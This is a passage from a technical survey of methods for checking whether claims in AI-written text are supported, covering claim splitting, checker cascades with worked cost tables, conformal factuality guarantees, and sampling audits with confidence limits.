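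Later work suggests the benefit of splitting a claim depends on the evidence given for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested whether splitting helps models judge if a claim is true. On one dataset, splitting raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points when each part came with its own matching evidence, but made almost no difference when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding noisy parts without evidence of their own lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points.

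Splitting probably makes little difference in a product that checks summaries, because every part is checked against the same document. It seems more promising when a system searches for evidence separately for each fact. Even so, *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several studies in which the splitting method affected the results but didn't improve them consistently across checkers and text lengths.

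The splitting step can also fail and let through the kind of error it is supposed to prevent. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes cases where a model did not split a claim with several parts, and the checker passed the whole claim because the evidence supported some of them.

### Sending doubtful claims to a better checker

A *cascade* runs a cheap checker on everything and sends some of the claims to a larger model or a person. The choice of claims matters a lot. Suppose the larger model misses 10% of unsupported claims, wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, and has the final say on any claim it receives. For the same 1,000 claims, with the cheap checker's threshold at 0.5, the results would be:

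| Claims sent to the larger model | Number sent | Missed errors | False alarms | Cost of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 135 | $0 |
| Flagged claims | 205 | 37 | 14 | $1.83 |
| Passed claims scoring below 0.9 | 195 | 14 | 153 | $1.74 |
| Both of these groups | 400 | 21 | 31 | $3.57 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | $8.93 |

The costs are based on the price of GPT-6 Astra as given by do Rosario and Atef. Sending only the flagged claims to the larger model removes most false alarms but makes misses slightly more common. The 30 errors that the smaller checker missed never reach the larger model, which also wrongly clears 7 of the errors that the smaller checker caught. To reduce misses, a cascade has to recheck some of the claims that passed.

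The table's estimates are optimistic because they assume that the larger model does as well on doubtful claims as on others. Checkers tend to miss the same errors, so the larger model would probably miss more than 10% of the errors that the smaller checker missed.

The system in *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) detects hallucinations by comparing a model's answers with each other, and consults a second model only when that comparison is inconclusive. It kept 95% of the second model's benefit but reduced computation by only 13.5% to 28%. Thresholds chosen on one set of questions also worked on others, although this doesn't show that they would work on a different kind of text. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a cascade of language-model judges and decides when to trust each one, with a statistical guarantee that the final verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate. It often achieved higher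 precision than the strongest judge alone.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) shows how a cascade can fail. A small model solved maths problems, a second model judged the solutions without seeing the right answers, and rejected problems went to a stronger model. As the judge, GPT-4o-mini missed 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. This matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that better writers make errors that are harder to catch. Because the study tested maths solutions, it isn't direct evidence about checking against documents.

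A stronger judge reduced missed errors. On hard problems, GPT-4.1 missed only about 5% of the wrong solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all solutions, and Rajput and colleagues conclude that this cancels the savings that cascades are meant to provide. They seem to attribute a bit too much of that loss to the judge. The small model got 39% of the problems wrong, so about four fifths of the rejections were correct. Most of the lost savings came from using a weak model on problems that were too hard for it.

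Rajput and colleagues also tried to improve the small model by training it on the stronger model's answers to rejected problems, but the training made it worse. According to the cascade's own judge, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong throughout, while the true share ranged from 14% to 32%. These figures come from a single training run, but the cause is general, because a judge can't count the errors it misses. A company that monitors its product with the same checker that filters the answers would have the same problem.

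A product can also choose claims for review by looking for disagreement between two different kinds of checker. *InteGround* (2025) found that large language models tend to fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge, while entailment models are stricter. Adding an entailment model's verdicts to the larger model's prompt made its judgments more cautious but somewhat reduced overall performance. A product could instead keep the verdicts separate and send disagreements to a person. That person would see errors that only one checker missed, but not errors that both missed.

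Human review is slow. Seo and colleagues needed four minutes for each disputed label. At that rate, one person would need almost 27 hours to review the 400 claims in the larger queue above, though ordinary claims should go faster.

For some errors, a simple lookup is better value than a language model. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools that check whether citations are genuine. Language models cost about 100 times as much per citation as rule-based tools, which run locally for a fraction of a cent. Letting the models use tools over several steps multiplied the cost again without a matching gain. *HALLMARK* concludes that language models are worth the cost mainly when errors are common or people review the flags.

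### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

The methods so far reduce misses by an amount that varies from one product to the next. *Conformal factuality* instead lets a developer choose an error rate in advance and removes low-scoring claims until that rate holds. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method, which adapts a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It works with any score, including that of a small checker:

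1. Collect $n$ answers of the kind that the product will write. Split each into claims, score the claims, and have people label them as supported or unsupported.
2. For each answer $i$, let $r_i$ be the highest score of any unsupported claim, or 0 if there is none. Removing every claim with a score up to $r_i$ would leave only supported claims.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and sort the values $r_i$ from lowest to highest. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the value at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
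4. In every new answer, keep only the claims that score above $\hat q$, and merge them into a shorter answer.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{every claim that remains is supported}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For example, suppose there are nine labelled answers, the acceptable error rate is 20%, and the values of $r_i$, in order, are 0, 0, 0.12, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.93. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the cut-off is the eighth value, 0.74. The three sentences about the library scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.71, so the system deletes the incorrect sentence about the donor and keeps the other two.

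If a new answer comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, the highest score among its unsupported claims is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 8/10 chance of falling in the lowest eight, in which case the cut-off removes every unsupported claim. Otherwise, as with an answer that has an unsupported claim at 0.95, an error remains.

A stricter guarantee needs more labelled answers. With nine labelled answers, an error rate of 10% would put the cut-off at the highest value, 0.93. A rate of 5% would require a tenth value, but there are only nine, so the system would have to delete everything. A 5% error rate needs at least 19 labelled answers.

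The guarantee covers whole answers, so it is stronger than the same rate for single claims. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory. Filtering cut the share of answers with errors from 70% to 20% for short biographies, from 22% to 7% for factual questions and from 25% to 5% for maths problems, while keeping most of the claims.

### What the guarantee depends on

The labelled answers have to resemble the ones the product will produce. A new language model, search engine or group of users can change the product's answers enough that the developer needs to label new ones.

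The guarantee's value also depends on how accurate the labels are. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the guarantee holds for any definition of support, including the verdicts of an automated fact-checker. But if a checker supplies the labels, the guarantee only limits how often that checker would flag an answer, and doesn't cover errors the checker can't detect.

The promised rate is an average over both questions and the labelled samples a developer might have drawn. A system that gives error-free answers 90% of the time overall might do so 95% of the time on the easy four fifths of questions and only 70% on the rest. With a 90% target, the true rate that results from one particular sample of 50 labelled answers could easily be anywhere between 81% and 97%.

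An inaccurate checker doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the filter delete more. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the quality of the result depends on how well the scores identify unsupported claims and on how common such claims are. If a checker often gives unsupported claims a score of 0.95, the cut-off has to rise above 0.95 to exclude them, which may also remove most of the correct claims.

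In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on biographies, maths problems and search questions. Every question came with a document that contained or implied the answer, so the results don't cover failed searches. They found that strict targets left few correct claims in the answers, whichever scoring method they used. Some answers ended up empty, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as free of errors, so a system could meet its target partly by returning empty answers.

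They also tested what happens when the guarantee's conditions are deliberately broken. When the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the answers from a smaller model, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in maths. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data as well restored the guarantee, but it left many more answers empty, and in practice a developer wouldn't know how many to add.

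Small entailment models scored the claims as well as large language models or better. Chen and colleagues report that the small models needed over 100 times less computation, but their estimates give a factor of about 29 for one run of the language model used for comparison. Some of their tests averaged five runs per claim, which may explain the difference.

Deleting claims one at a time can also leave an argument that no longer makes sense, because a correct step in a proof may depend on an earlier step that the filter removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining steps are coherent as well as correct. No version of the method can restore a missing fact, such as the £100 deposit in the room-hire example.

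### Auditing the claims that passed

A developer who doesn't want to delete anything can still limit how many errors remain, by having people check a random sample of the claims that passed. If a share $p$ of passed claims is unsupported, the chance of finding no errors among $n$ claims is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

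With 300 claims and no errors, $p$ is about 1%, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of passed claims are unsupported. The sample is still useful if it contains errors:

| Errors among 300 passed claims | Best estimate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 11 | 3.7% | 6.0% |

The last row is roughly what an audit of the 1,000-claim example would find, since 3.8% of the passed claims there are unsupported.

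Auditing passed claims limits the false omission rate, but to put a useful limit on the miss rate, the developer also needs to know how many errors the checker catches. If the checker passes 79.5% of claims and the audit finds no errors, at most 0.8% of all claims are missed errors. If people have also confirmed that 7% of all claims are correctly flagged errors, the miss rate is at most 0.8/7.8, or about 10%.

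The labels are fairly cheap. *VeriTrail* (2025) reports costs of $1,350 for a dataset of 560 claims and $5,200 for one of 3,158 claims. At those rates, an audit of 300 claims would cost about $500 to $720. Lawyers or doctors would charge more, but a company that sells a legal or medical product can probably afford them.

The limit's validity depends on how the audit is done. Auditors should read the source without seeing the checker's explanation, because the CSIRO experiment suggests that an explanation would make them overlook errors. If they catch only 74% of errors, like the people with the full article in that experiment, an audit of 300 claims that finds no errors gives a limit of about 1.3% instead of 1%. Each claim should also come from a different answer, because errors tend to cluster and several claims from the same answer therefore reveal less. The result applies only to the system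 audited, so a new model or checker needs a new audit.

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one subject. If 30 of the 300 claims are medical and none of them is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate for medical claims is still about 9.5%. Because typical errors differ so much between domains, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting a checker's performance separately for each one, and they expect no single remedy to work in all of them.

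### What to show the reader

Audit results could replace some of the vague labels that products now use. "Reviewers found 3 errors in 300 checked sentences about housing law" gives readers much more information than "verified". Providers could publish the miss rate and false alarm rate for each subject alongside this label. A short label such as "matches the council's web page from 2023" describes what the checker did, and readers can see from the date that the page may be old. Products should also mark the sentences that the checker skipped, so that readers don't mistake a sentence like "Saturday should be no problem!" for a checked claim.

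Judging by the Google DeepMind study, showing readers the evidence is safer than showing them a verdict with an explanation. The passage shown as evidence should include its heading, because the sentence about free rooms for charities is misleading without the heading "Proposals for next year".

InFi-Checker writes out its evidence for each sentence, but simpler checkers can provide evidence too. A small checker that scores a document in chunks has already found the highest-scoring chunk, and the product can display it. For the wrong sentence about the library, that chunk contains the words "The city paid most of it", so a reader who looks at it can see the error that the checker missed.
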